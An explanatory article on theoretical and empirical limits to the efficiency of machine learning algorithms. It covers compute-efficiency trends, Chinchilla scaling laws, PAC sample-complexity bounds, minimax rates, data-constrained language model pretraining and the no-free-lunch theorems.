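# Theoretical limits on the efficiency of learning algorithms

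## What would a ceiling on learning efficiency be?

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns examples into a rule for handling new cases. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, begins as a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes those numbers step by step until the model predicts text well, one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Because of better algorithms, the computation needed to score 93% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

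Halving of this kind must eventually stop. The ceiling is the greatest efficiency that any algorithm, known or unknown, could reach on a stated task with stated resources. A method that has stopped improving may therefore have reached only its own limit, while a different method could still improve a lot.

### Examples, computation and memory

Learning uses data, computation and memory. Data is counted in examples, or in tokens for text. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The memory a model takes up depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits each one occupies. Algorithmic efficiency is how little of these resources a method needs to reach a given level of performance, and a method can be at its limit for one resource while wasting another.

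Suppose a learner has to find a hidden yes-or-no rule, and knows only that 100 bits are enough to describe it. The learner could go through every candidate rule and discard each one that disagrees with an example. If each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates, roughly 100 examples will identify the rule. No learner could be sure of success with fewer, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. The learner also needs little memory, since it stores only the examples and the candidate it is testing. But there are 2^100 candidates, or about 1.3e30 (1e30 is a 1 followed by 30 zeros). Checking them all is impractical, because even at one operation each it would take more than a million times the computation of a 1e24 FLOP training run.

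In language models, computation, model size and training data trade off against one another. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the network uses one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, uses about four more operations. The three models below were trained with similar amounts of computation, divided very differently between parameters and tokens. The sizes and token counts come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) and a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026); the last two columns are calculated from them.

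| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Computation (6ND) | Memory at 16 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 | 5.0e23 FLOP | 560 GB |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9e23 FLOP | 140 GB |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,875 | 7.2e23 FLOP | 16 GB |

Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests with a quarter of the parameters, so Gopher's developers had used too much of their training budget on parameters and too little on text. Llama 3 8B looks unbalanced in the other direction. Its developers deliberately trained it on far more text than the training budget alone would justify, to get a small model that is cheap to run.

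Counting operations can also miss improvements in memory use. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. The original version could in principle take in a text of any length, but beyond a fairly short length its memory use left the processors almost idle. A change made in 2019 made long texts practical but reduced quality somewhat, and later variants recovered most of the loss.

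### Effective compute

A model's loss is the average penalty for its predictions, so lower is better. For text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual token, measured in bits or nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose one laboratory trains a model to a certain loss with 1e24 FLOP, and another later reaches the same loss with 1e23 FLOP. Computational efficiency has then risen by one order of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of ten. If the second laboratory uses 1e24 FLOP with its better method, its effective compute is 1e25 FLOP. Effective compute is the physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gain over the older algorithms.

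The multiplier covers more than algorithms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, includes better training data in it and suspects that data account for most of the recent gains. The size of a gain therefore depends on the "stated resources". DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. That is a gain of about 1.5 OOMs, but only for someone who already has BERT, because the larger model has to be trained first.

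### Less computation, or more performance?

The laboratories in the example could do the old job with a tenth of the computation or do a better job with the same computation. Pilz and colleagues call the first the access effect, because more people can then afford a given performance, and the second the performance effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates both from a single set of test scores. It finds that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, and that capability at fixed computation rises each year by roughly half the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Both figures have wide uncertainty.

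A ceiling on learning efficiency could therefore mean either the least computation that could ever reach today's performance or the most performance that today's computation could ever yield. People often quote a ceiling in orders of magnitude without saying which they mean.

The computation needed for a given level of performance cannot shrink forever. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) points out that nobody will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator. More strictly, a machine with fixed memory and fixed running time can run only a finite number of programs, so for any task that can be scored, at least one of those programs is the best.

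Neither version helps locate the ceiling. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible contents, a number more than 2,400 digits long, so nobody can search through them all for the best program. A calculator doing a thousand operations a second would complete about 1e12 in thirty years, 12 orders of magnitude fewer than a 1e24 FLOP training run. The least computation that could train an expert might lie almost anywhere in that gap, so the calculator argument is compatible with progress stopping next year or continuing for decades.

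Forethought, a research organisation, guesses that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after the arrival of AI that can do all AI research. By this it means more capability from a fixed amount of computation. It supposes, for the sake of the calculation, that training such an AI takes 1e28 FLOP. An improvement of 16 orders of magnitude would then make a 1e28 FLOP run perform as well as 1e44 FLOP would have done with the old methods. If the improvement instead meant reaching the same capability with less computation, training would take only 1e12 FLOP, about what a calculator could do in thirty years, which is close to absurd. Forethought's estimate may still be wrong, but it does not require an expert to be trained with almost no computation.

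Evidence also suggests that some improvements help more at larger compute budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern Transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 1e23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, though Epoch AI points out that this extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, someone shrinking a training run gains less from these improvements than someone who keeps the budget large.

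For some tasks, however, greater efficiency can do more to lower costs than to improve results. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, as Pilz and colleagues note, so greater efficiency can hardly improve their accuracy, but it can still reduce the cost of reaching it. It is reasonable to expect more room for better results in open-ended work such as research or programming, where no perfect score is in sight.

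### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data and computation grow. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the loss added by having a finite model, because even with perfect training, N parameters can only approximate the ideal predictor. The term B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The 2022 values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B =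 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Those values have since been superseded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt much of the data from a published chart and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, though B has a standard error of about 1,300. The 2022 values imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same formula to a different collection of web text and gets different constants.

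The formula is better at dividing a compute budget than at predicting results far outside the range of the fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the recommended split still holds when the inputs contain sizeable errors. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the predictions get worse the more a model differs from those used in the fit. A rival formula in *Skaling* (2026) has smaller errors on the same data.

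Minimising L while holding 6ND fixed gives the best division of a compute budget. N should grow in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). Since a and b are nearly equal, both exponents are close to one half, and the ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale. With the corrected constants, the best possible run ends about 0.21 nats above E at 1e23 FLOP and about 0.14 nats above it at 1e24 FLOP. Each further tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining gap.

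This gives the laboratories' tenfold gain a place in the formula, and different improvements enter it at different points:

- A better architecture lets the same number of parameters approximate text more closely, which lowers A or raises a.
- Better optimisers and better-chosen data make each token count for more, which lowers B or raises b.
- Rebalancing, the step from Gopher to Chinchilla, leaves every constant alone and picks a better N and D for the same budget.
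- Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, loosen the link C ≈ 6ND.
- Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory without reducing N.

No improvement to the learner lowers E, so long as the text and the context available to the model stay the same.

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models*, tried to find out how much the choice of data alone could speed up training. They searched for a near-ideal weighting of every training example at every step, which took so much computation that they used a Transformer of only 1.7 million parameters and trained it on simple children's stories. Training went 2.41 times faster. In a related law for loss against training steps, both the constant and the exponent improved, the exponent from 0.12 to 0.14. The better exponent matters more, because its benefit grows with the length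 of training. It is unknown whether the exponent would also improve in a model thousands of times larger.

Loss is a poor guide to how much more performance today's computation could yield. In the corrected formula, no new method could lower the loss of a 1e24 FLOP run by more than about 0.14 nats, but that small reduction could still separate a mediocre system from a very capable one. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage of training that comes after the model has learned to predict text and teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

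### How firm is each limit?

Claims about where improvement must stop differ greatly in strength.

| Kind of limit | Example | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A yes-or-no example supplies at most one bit | Nothing, where its conditions hold |
| Theorem resting on an unproved assumption | If a cipher is secure, no feasible computation can learn to predict its output | A fast algorithm for the problem assumed to be hard |
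| Empirical regularity of present architectures | The exponents in the Chinchilla formula | A new architecture, training method or kind of data |
| Forecaster's judgment | Forethought's range of 6 to 16 OOMs | Better evidence, or a different guess |

The LSTM shows that an empirical regularity is weak evidence for a limit on learning. A researcher who had plotted its losses against computation and treated the curve as a general law of learning would have been wrong by a factor of 26 at 3e16 FLOP, a tiny amount of computation. The Chinchilla exponents could also turn out not to be a general law. Forecasters' estimates are even weaker evidence, as the forecasters acknowledge. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, and describes itself as a rough research note.

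Theorems can set firm limits on learning efficiency, but their conditions may not match the case at hand. Hoffmann and colleagues compare their data exponent with a classical result for training methods like theirs, which improve a model by small steps on batches of examples. Under that result, the data penalty can shrink no faster than 1/D^(1/2), so halving it takes at least four times as much data. Halving it takes nearly seven times as much at the corrected exponent of 0.37, and twelve times at the 0.28 reported in 2022. This gap suggests room for improvement, but the limit may not apply to human text, because the theorem covers the hardest problems in a broad class and nobody has shown that human text is among them.

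## How few examples can any learner need?

Statisticians and computer scientists have proved lower bounds on how many examples a learner needs. These bounds hold even for a learner with unlimited computation, but each applies only to the hardest problem in a family.

### Learning a yes-or-no rule

The usual setting is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives random examples with correct yes-or-no labels and returns a rule for labelling new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule must have an error rate of at most ε. The δ allows for unlucky draws of examples, which could mislead any learner. The learner is given a class of rules that includes the true one, and must meet this standard for every rule in the class and every distribution of examples. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which a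 learner can do this.

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible its class of rules is, which researchers measure by the class's VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis). A class shatters a set of points if it contains a rule for every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Rules of the form "yes above some threshold" on a line have d = 1, because they can label a single point either way but can't label the lower of two points yes and the higher one no. Straight lines dividing a plane have d = 3. On a shattered set, knowing some of the labels doesn't help a learner guess the rest.

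In *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues used this fact to prove that any learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100. Their proof constructs a bad case from d shattered points. One point comes up with probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 points are rare and share the remaining 8ε equally. With (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, the learner draws a rare point only about (d − 1)/4 times, so it usually sees fewer than half of them. It can only guess the labels of the rare points it has not seen, and it guesses wrong half the time. Its average error is then at least 8ε × ½ × ½ = 2ε, twice what the task allows.

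For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 3,122 examples. About 250 of them will be rare points, covering about 220 of the 999 distinct ones. The learner has to guess the labels of the other 780 or so and gets about 390 wrong, for an error rate of 3%, three times the target. The true requirement must therefore be higher than 3,122, and Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did not seriously try to find the best constant in their proof. They also report a bound for the average error, (d − 1)/(2eε) with e ≈ 2.718, which gives about 18,400 examples.

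A learner also needs more examples to reach higher confidence. Suppose two rules differ only in a region that comes up with probability ε. A learner that never draws an example from that region cannot tell the rules apart, and the chance of drawing none in m examples is (1 − ε)^m. Keeping that chance below δ takes at least ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/δ) examples, or 456 for ε = δ = 0.01. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples this number. Together, the two bounds require on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

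The most obvious learner returns any rule in the class that fits all the examples. For decades, the best general guarantee for any learner exceeded the lower bound on the number of examples by a logarithmic factor. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed this factor with a learner that trains many rules on heavily overlapping subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee matches the lower bound up to a constant for any class. A learner that must return a rule from the class cannot always avoid the extra factor, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026).

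Clever algorithms therefore can't reduce the number of examples much in the worst case. The obvious learner needs at most a constant multiple of log(1/ε) times as many examples as the best possible one, and for ε = 0.01 the natural logarithm is only 4.6. Any large reduction requires a problem that is easier than the worst case and a learner that exploits whatever makes it easier.

### How much information an example carries

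Many problems ask for a number or a probability instead of a yes or no. For these, researchers often use Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe as the oldest information-theoretic tool for impossibility results and arguably still the most versatile. Suppose the truth is one of M equally likely hypotheses, so that identifying it takes log₂ M bits. If the examples supply I bits about which hypothesis is true, then

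probability of choosing wrongly ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

If the examples are independent given the truth, n examples provide at most n times as much information about it as one example does. A learner with too few examples must therefore often be wrong, no matter how it processes them.

A learner that is allowed to fail one time in ten needs at least 89 examples with yes-or-no labels to identify a hidden rule that takes 100 bits to describe. If random errors flip 11% of the labels, each label carries at most half a bit, and the minimum doubles to 178. If they flip 40%, each label carries at most 0.029 bits, and the learner needs more than 3,000 examples.

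The same argument covers continuous quantities once the researcher picks a suitable finite set of hypotheses. The hypotheses must be far enough apart that an accurate estimate would identify the true one, but close enough together that examples barely distinguish them. Scarlett and Cevher give an example in which only one of many inputs affects the outcome. With a million inputs and an effect that could be positive or negative, there are two million hypotheses, so identifying the true one takes about 21 bits of information. If each input is either +1 or −1 and the effect is a tenth as large as the typical noise, each measurement provides at most 0.0072 bits, so the learner needs about 2,500 measurements to be right nine times in ten. Halving the effect quadruples the number of measurements needed. Without the information that only one input matters, the problem would be far harder because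 the learner would have to estimate a million separate effects.

### Smooth functions of many inputs

Suppose a learner has to estimate an unknown function from noisy measurements and knows only that the function is smooth. Let s be the number of derivatives it has and let d now stand for the number of inputs. Stone, in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found the best rate any method can guarantee. Expressed as mean squared error, it is

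n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

Statisticians call this a minimax rate, because it is the smallest error that a method can guarantee against the hardest function in the class.

Stone's rate follows from a counting argument. The input space can be divided into about h^(−d) cells of width h. In each cell, a function with s derivatives could have a bump, up or down, about h^s high. Determining the bump's direction from noisy examples takes a number of them proportional to 1/h^(2s), and examples from one cell give no information about the bumps in the others. The learner therefore needs about h^(−(2s+d)) examples in total to bring its squared error down to h^(2s).

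With s = 2, halving the squared error means halving h^4. Each cell then needs twice as many examples, and the number of cells rises by a factor of 2^(d/4). For a function of 10 inputs, the total number of examples grows by a factor of 2 × 2^2.5, or about 11. For 100 inputs, it grows by a factor of 2 × 2^25 = 2^26, or about 67 million.

### Why networks do better than the worst case

Image classifiers learn well from about a million photographs, although a colour photograph 224 pixels on a side consists of 150,528 numbers. If recognising objects were as hard as learning the worst smooth function of that many inputs, error would fall with an exponent of about 0.00003 as examples were added, and more data would make no visible difference.

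Part of the reason may be that natural data has low intrinsic dimension. In photographs of a chair, for example, six numbers fix the camera's position and direction and a few more describe the lighting, so the photographs lie close to a surface of perhaps ten dimensions in the space of possible images. If a learner adapts to this surface, the number of examples it needs depends on the surface's dimension rather than the number of pixels.

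In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), Sharma and Kaplan used this idea to explain why loss falls as a power of model size. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues gave a similar account for data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). If D examples cover a surface of dimension d, a new case typically lies about D^(−1/d) from the nearest example. If a network in effect draws straight lines between examples, its error grows with the square of that distance, so its squared error shrinks as D^(−4/d). Stone's exponent for s = 2 is lower, at 4/(4 + d), because his learner also has to average out noise.

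For the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.37, the formula without noise gives text a dimension of about 11, and Stone's formula gives about 7. These figures show how far text is from the worst case for its apparent size, but they are hardly measurements, because text consists of discrete symbols and has no obvious dimension to check them against. Sharma and Kaplan could check their formula on artificial tasks because they controlled the dimension of those tasks.

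Compositional structure can also help. A function of 100 inputs may work in stages that each combine only two numbers. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that, for functions of this kind, the error of a suitable deep network depends on the number of inputs to the widest stage, apart from logarithmic factors. If every stage has two inputs and s = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data, rather than 67 million times as much. The theorem assumes that training finds a network that fits the data nearly as well as possible, but finding one may take too much computation.

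Other theories trace the exponent to correlations in the data. In Majumdar (2026), *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, the exponent for data depends on how quickly the correlations shared across tasks decay and on how much of the useful signal lies in the strongest ones. In this theory, architecture affects the exponent for model size but not the exponent for data. If the theory is right, a better architecture could reduce the data needed only by a constant factor.

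Neural networks with enough parameters to memorise every example, errors included, often predict new cases well. Researchers call this benign overfitting. It is puzzling because the PAC bound suggests that a larger network needs more examples, since a network's VC dimension grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters. In linear models, benign overfitting happens when the data vary slightly in a great many directions. The memorised noise spreads across these directions and hardly affects predictions on new cases.

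Language models that see the same text repeatedly do not have this protection. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained Transformers on 10 million to 100 million tokens of web text. The loss on new text reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes through the data (epochs), then rose while the loss on the training text kept falling.

### Can better methods change the exponent?

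Laboratories may soon run short of text to train on before they run short of computation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fits the Chinchilla formula to models of 14 to 600 million parameters and finds a data exponent of 0.435. With that exponent, halving the part of the loss that the formula attributes to limited data takes 4.9 times as much text, and the supply would need more than fifty years to grow that much at 3% a year.

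| Problem | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error term |
|---|---|---|
| Worst smooth function of 100 inputs (Stone) | 0.04 | 67 million times |
| Web text with unlimited computation (Kim and colleagues) | 0.23 to 0.24 | 18 to 20 times |
| Worst smooth function of 10 inputs (Stone) | 0.29 | 11 times |
| Chinchilla, corrected (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 0.37 | 6.5 times |
| Web text, one pass (Qin and colleagues) | 0.435 | 4.9 times |

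The three results for text come from different collections and different training methods, so the differences between them do not measure progress.

A lower constant in the data term saves the same proportion of data at every scale, whereas a higher exponent saves a larger proportion as the error shrinks. Halving the error takes 19 times as much data with an exponent of 0.235, but would take 10 times as much with 0.30.

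*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) suggested that choosing data well could reduce error faster than any power law. It analysed a simple learner that keeps only the most informative examples from a large pool. When the examples were ranked well enough, the error fell exponentially with the number kept, and in experiments image classifiers also beat the usual power law. But the learner needs the large pool to choose from, and the count leaves out the examples it discards. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that a token count is also an imperfect measure of information, since two collections of the same size can differ greatly in redundancy and quality.

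Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed set of 200 million tokens of web text, no larger pool to draw from, and as much computation as they liked. The standard approach, repeating the text and enlarging the model, soon failed. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss this approach reached was 3.75.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter a little at each step to discourage memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss kept falling as models grew, and extrapolating the fitted curve to an infinitely large model gave a loss of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of three separately trained models, each with 300 million parameters, gave a loss below 3.43. Extrapolating both the size and the number of models to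 infinity lowered the estimate to 3.17.

The standard approach would need 2.29 times as much text to match heavy weight decay and 5.17 times as much to match the infinite ensemble. Both figures are extrapolated from other extrapolations, but for a real ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, the figure was 3.75 times. Such an ensemble takes a lot of compute to run. To see whether a small model could keep the benefit, the team trained a new 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by eight others of that size. It retained 83% of the improvement.

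Kim and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. All three approaches had data exponents between 0.23 and 0.24, so the gains were in the constant. This is weak evidence about the exponent, because each curve has three parameters fitted to only four data points, and they expect the fits to be noisy. A modest difference in exponent could easily go unnoticed over an eightfold range of data.

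Theory does give some reason to expect the same exponent. Yang and colleagues analyse ensembles of simple models that learn a weighted sum of fixed, random features. The error of E such models has the form

shared error + (individual error − shared error)/E.

Averaging removes the error that comes from each model's own random features, but not the error the models share, which includes the effect of having seen the same limited data. In this theory, the shared error and the error of a single model that stops training at the right time shrink as the same power of the number of examples. An ensemble therefore reduces the error by a constant factor without changing the exponent. This result might not apply to real networks, because they learn their own features.

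Other experiments also find better constants but little sign of a better exponent. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tests methods that devote the first 1% or 5% of training to other material before ordinary text. With unlimited fresh text, no method had a significantly higher exponent than ordinary training when loss was measured against computation. Gu and colleagues did find a better exponent, but it describes progress per training step, and they weighted their training examples using text from the distribution on which they wanted the model to do well.

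Qin and colleagues estimate how many fresh tokens a repeated token is worth and find that the benefit of repeating text levels off. Their fit implies that for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, repetition can help at most as much as adding fresh text about four times the size of the original dataset. That would roughly halve the data term. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the same formula gives a limit of only about 0.6 times the dataset, though this extrapolates more than a hundredfold in model size.

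Repeating training data too many times can also do harm, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) find in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. Strong weight decay reduces the overfitting term in their formula by about 70%. When repetition starts to hurt depends on the size of the model. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), a model with 511 million parameters trained on a billion tokens did best after about six passes over the data, while some much smaller models showed no clear harm after 64.

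A new method can look more data-efficient than it is when the standard method it is compared with is poorly tuned. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked words, had seemed to learn more from repeated text than ordinary models, which predict the next word. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this on 100 million tokens, where the diffusion model had the lower loss (3.60 versus 3.88). With strong weight decay, both models improved and the ordinary one was slightly better (3.42 versus 3.48). Masking was still useful, since training ordinary models on masked text as well as normal text improved them about as much as having 1.3 times as much data.

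Xu and colleagues also find that the Chinchilla formula fits poorly when a model sees the same text many times. The formula treats the penalty for limited data as the same for every model size, but in their experiments the penalty grew with model size. A single "data exponent" may therefore not exist in this setting, which makes it harder to tell whether a method has improved it.

### Prior knowledge and chosen examples

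A lower bound on the number of examples depends on which rules could be true. A learner that starts out knowing more has fewer rules to choose from, so its bound is smaller. If it knows that the true rule is one of 1,000 instead of one of 2^100, it needs about 10 bits of information to identify the rule instead of 100. Every learner needs some prior assumption, because no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner beats guessing on average over all conceivable rules.

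A model can benefit from prior knowledge that isn't included in the count of its training examples. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, but also had the language model Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document up to 32 times. Adding the rewritten versions helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, after which the benefit appeared to level off. Having Llama insert explanations that connected the parts of each document helped as much as having 1.80 times as much real text. Llama had learned from trillions of tokens, so these models benefited indirectly from far more than 200 million. The team expects similar gains if the rewriting model learns only from the same data as its student, but has not trained such a model from scratch.

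The bounds for yes-or-no rules also assume that examples arrive at random. A learner that can choose its own examples sometimes needs far fewer. To find a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, it needs ten answers if it always asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval, because each answer then provides one full bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can. With random examples it would need about 2,000 to narrow the interval as far on average, because nearly all of them would fall where it already knew the answer.

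Choosing examples helps less when the labels are unrelated. In the case that Ehrenfeucht and colleagues constructed, with d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a learner would need about 17,000 random examples to bring its average error down to 1%, because most draws repeat the common point. If it could choose which points to have labeled, it would still need about 750, because knowing the label of one rare point doesn't help it predict the label of another.

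## Do such limits hold for every kind of data?

The worst cases in the previous section rely on points whose labels are unrelated to one another. If all data were like that, no learner could do better than guessing on a new case. The no-free-lunch theorems start from this observation and show that a learner can beat chance on some problems only by doing worse than chance on others, so no single learner is the most efficient for every kind of data.

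### Four inputs and sixteen labellings

Suppose there are four possible inputs, each labelled yes or no, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of the first three inputs and has to predict the fourth. Whatever the three labels are, exactly two labellings agree with them, one with a yes for the fourth input and one with a no. Any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. The first three labels can form eight patterns, so every learner is right for 8 of the 16 labellings, or 50%.

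A learner might assume that the labels switch at most once, from no to yes. The five labellings that fit this assumption, called threshold patterns, are NNNN, NNNY, NNYY, NYYY and YYYY. If the learner guesses no after three noes, it gets the fourth label right for four of the five. But it must then be right for only four of the other eleven labellings (36%). A learner that always made the opposite guess would be right for seven of those eleven (64%) but only one of the five threshold patterns (20%).

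David Wolpert proved the general result in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). He scored each prediction as either right or wrong, measured error only on inputs outside the training data, and gave equal weight to every possible labelling of the inputs. Under these conditions, all learners have the same average error. Cross-validation, for example, chooses between methods by testing them on examples held back from training. On this average, it does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method with the worst test results.

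Wolpert also showed that a learner with a small VC dimension and few errors on a large training set may still do badly on unseen inputs. This is consistent with the guarantees of PAC learning. If coin flips decide the labels, a learner with a small class of rules will almost never fit a large training set. When it does, the fit is luck, and the learner still can't predict the unseen labels better than chance.

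Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) proved a similar result for search, where an algorithm looks for the best of a finite set of options and learns the value of each only by testing it. Averaged over every possible assignment of values to options, all algorithms find equally good values after the same number of tests, so an algorithm that moves towards better options is on average no better at finding the maximum than one that moves towards worse options. Only tests of new options count, not repeated tests or the computation needed to choose what to test. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert compared counting only new options to scoring a learner only on unseen examples.

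### A hard problem for every learner

A version of the theorem in a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David applies to any learner that sees at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs, without assuming that all labellings are equally likely. For each such learner, there is a problem on which its expected error is at least 25% but another learner makes no errors.

The proof makes all inputs equally likely, and at least half of them remain unseen. Averaged over all labellings, the learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, or at least a quarter of all inputs. At least one labelling must give an error of 25% or more, because an average cannot exceed its largest member. With four inputs and two random examples, the learner sees 1.75 different inputs on average, and its average error is 28%.

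The successful rival can be a trivial learner that ignores the data and always returns the labelling that happens to be correct, though nobody could have known in advance to choose it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, therefore conclude only that no learner that works from data alone succeeds wherever some other learner would. A learner's inductive bias, the assumptions it makes before it sees any data, will always suit some problems and not others.

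### Is every labelling equally likely?

Wolpert's stronger claim, that all learners are equal on average, depends on giving every labelling the same weight. This is the same as assuming that a fair coin decides each label, so the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the others. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this assumption simply defines a universe in which learning is impossible.

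Wolpert replied that as many weightings favour one learner as favour its rival. Anyone who prefers a particular learner must therefore justify the weighting that favours it. Wolpert and Macready add that even if real problems have structure, someone has to know what it is and build it into the algorithm.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that averaging over weightings repeats the same assumption at a higher level, because it treats all weightings as equally important. They also see little reason to think that nature draws problems from any fixed distribution. In their view, many standard algorithms take two inputs, data and a class of possible rules, and theorists can justify an algorithm relative to the class. PAC guarantees have this form, since they hold only when the class contains the true rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald have the better argument on this point, but both sides agree that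 a learner cannot generalise from data alone.

### Simple data and simple models

If real data have some structure in common, one inductive bias might suit most of them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that the common structure is simplicity. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the data. A very short program can produce a million alternating yeses and noes, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself can produce the results of a million coin flips. Fewer than one in 10^29 of all possible lists of a million labels can be shortened by 100 bits or more. Giving all labellings equal weight therefore puts almost all the weight on data without any usable pattern.

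Goldblum and colleagues proved their own no-free-lunch theorem on this basis. A trained model can be used to compress a dataset's labels, because labels that it predicts confidently and correctly take few bits to store. On random labels, the saving can hardly exceed the length of the model's description. A model that takes a million bits to describe could save at most about a million bits on a billion random yes-or-no labels, or 0.001 bits per label. Their networks compressed the labels of real datasets far more than this limit allows for random labels.

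They then tested whether neural networks favour simple patterns even on data the networks were not designed for. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, into images with one pixel for each column. Convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs, still learned to predict the labels well. A theoretical bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed came close to their actual test error.

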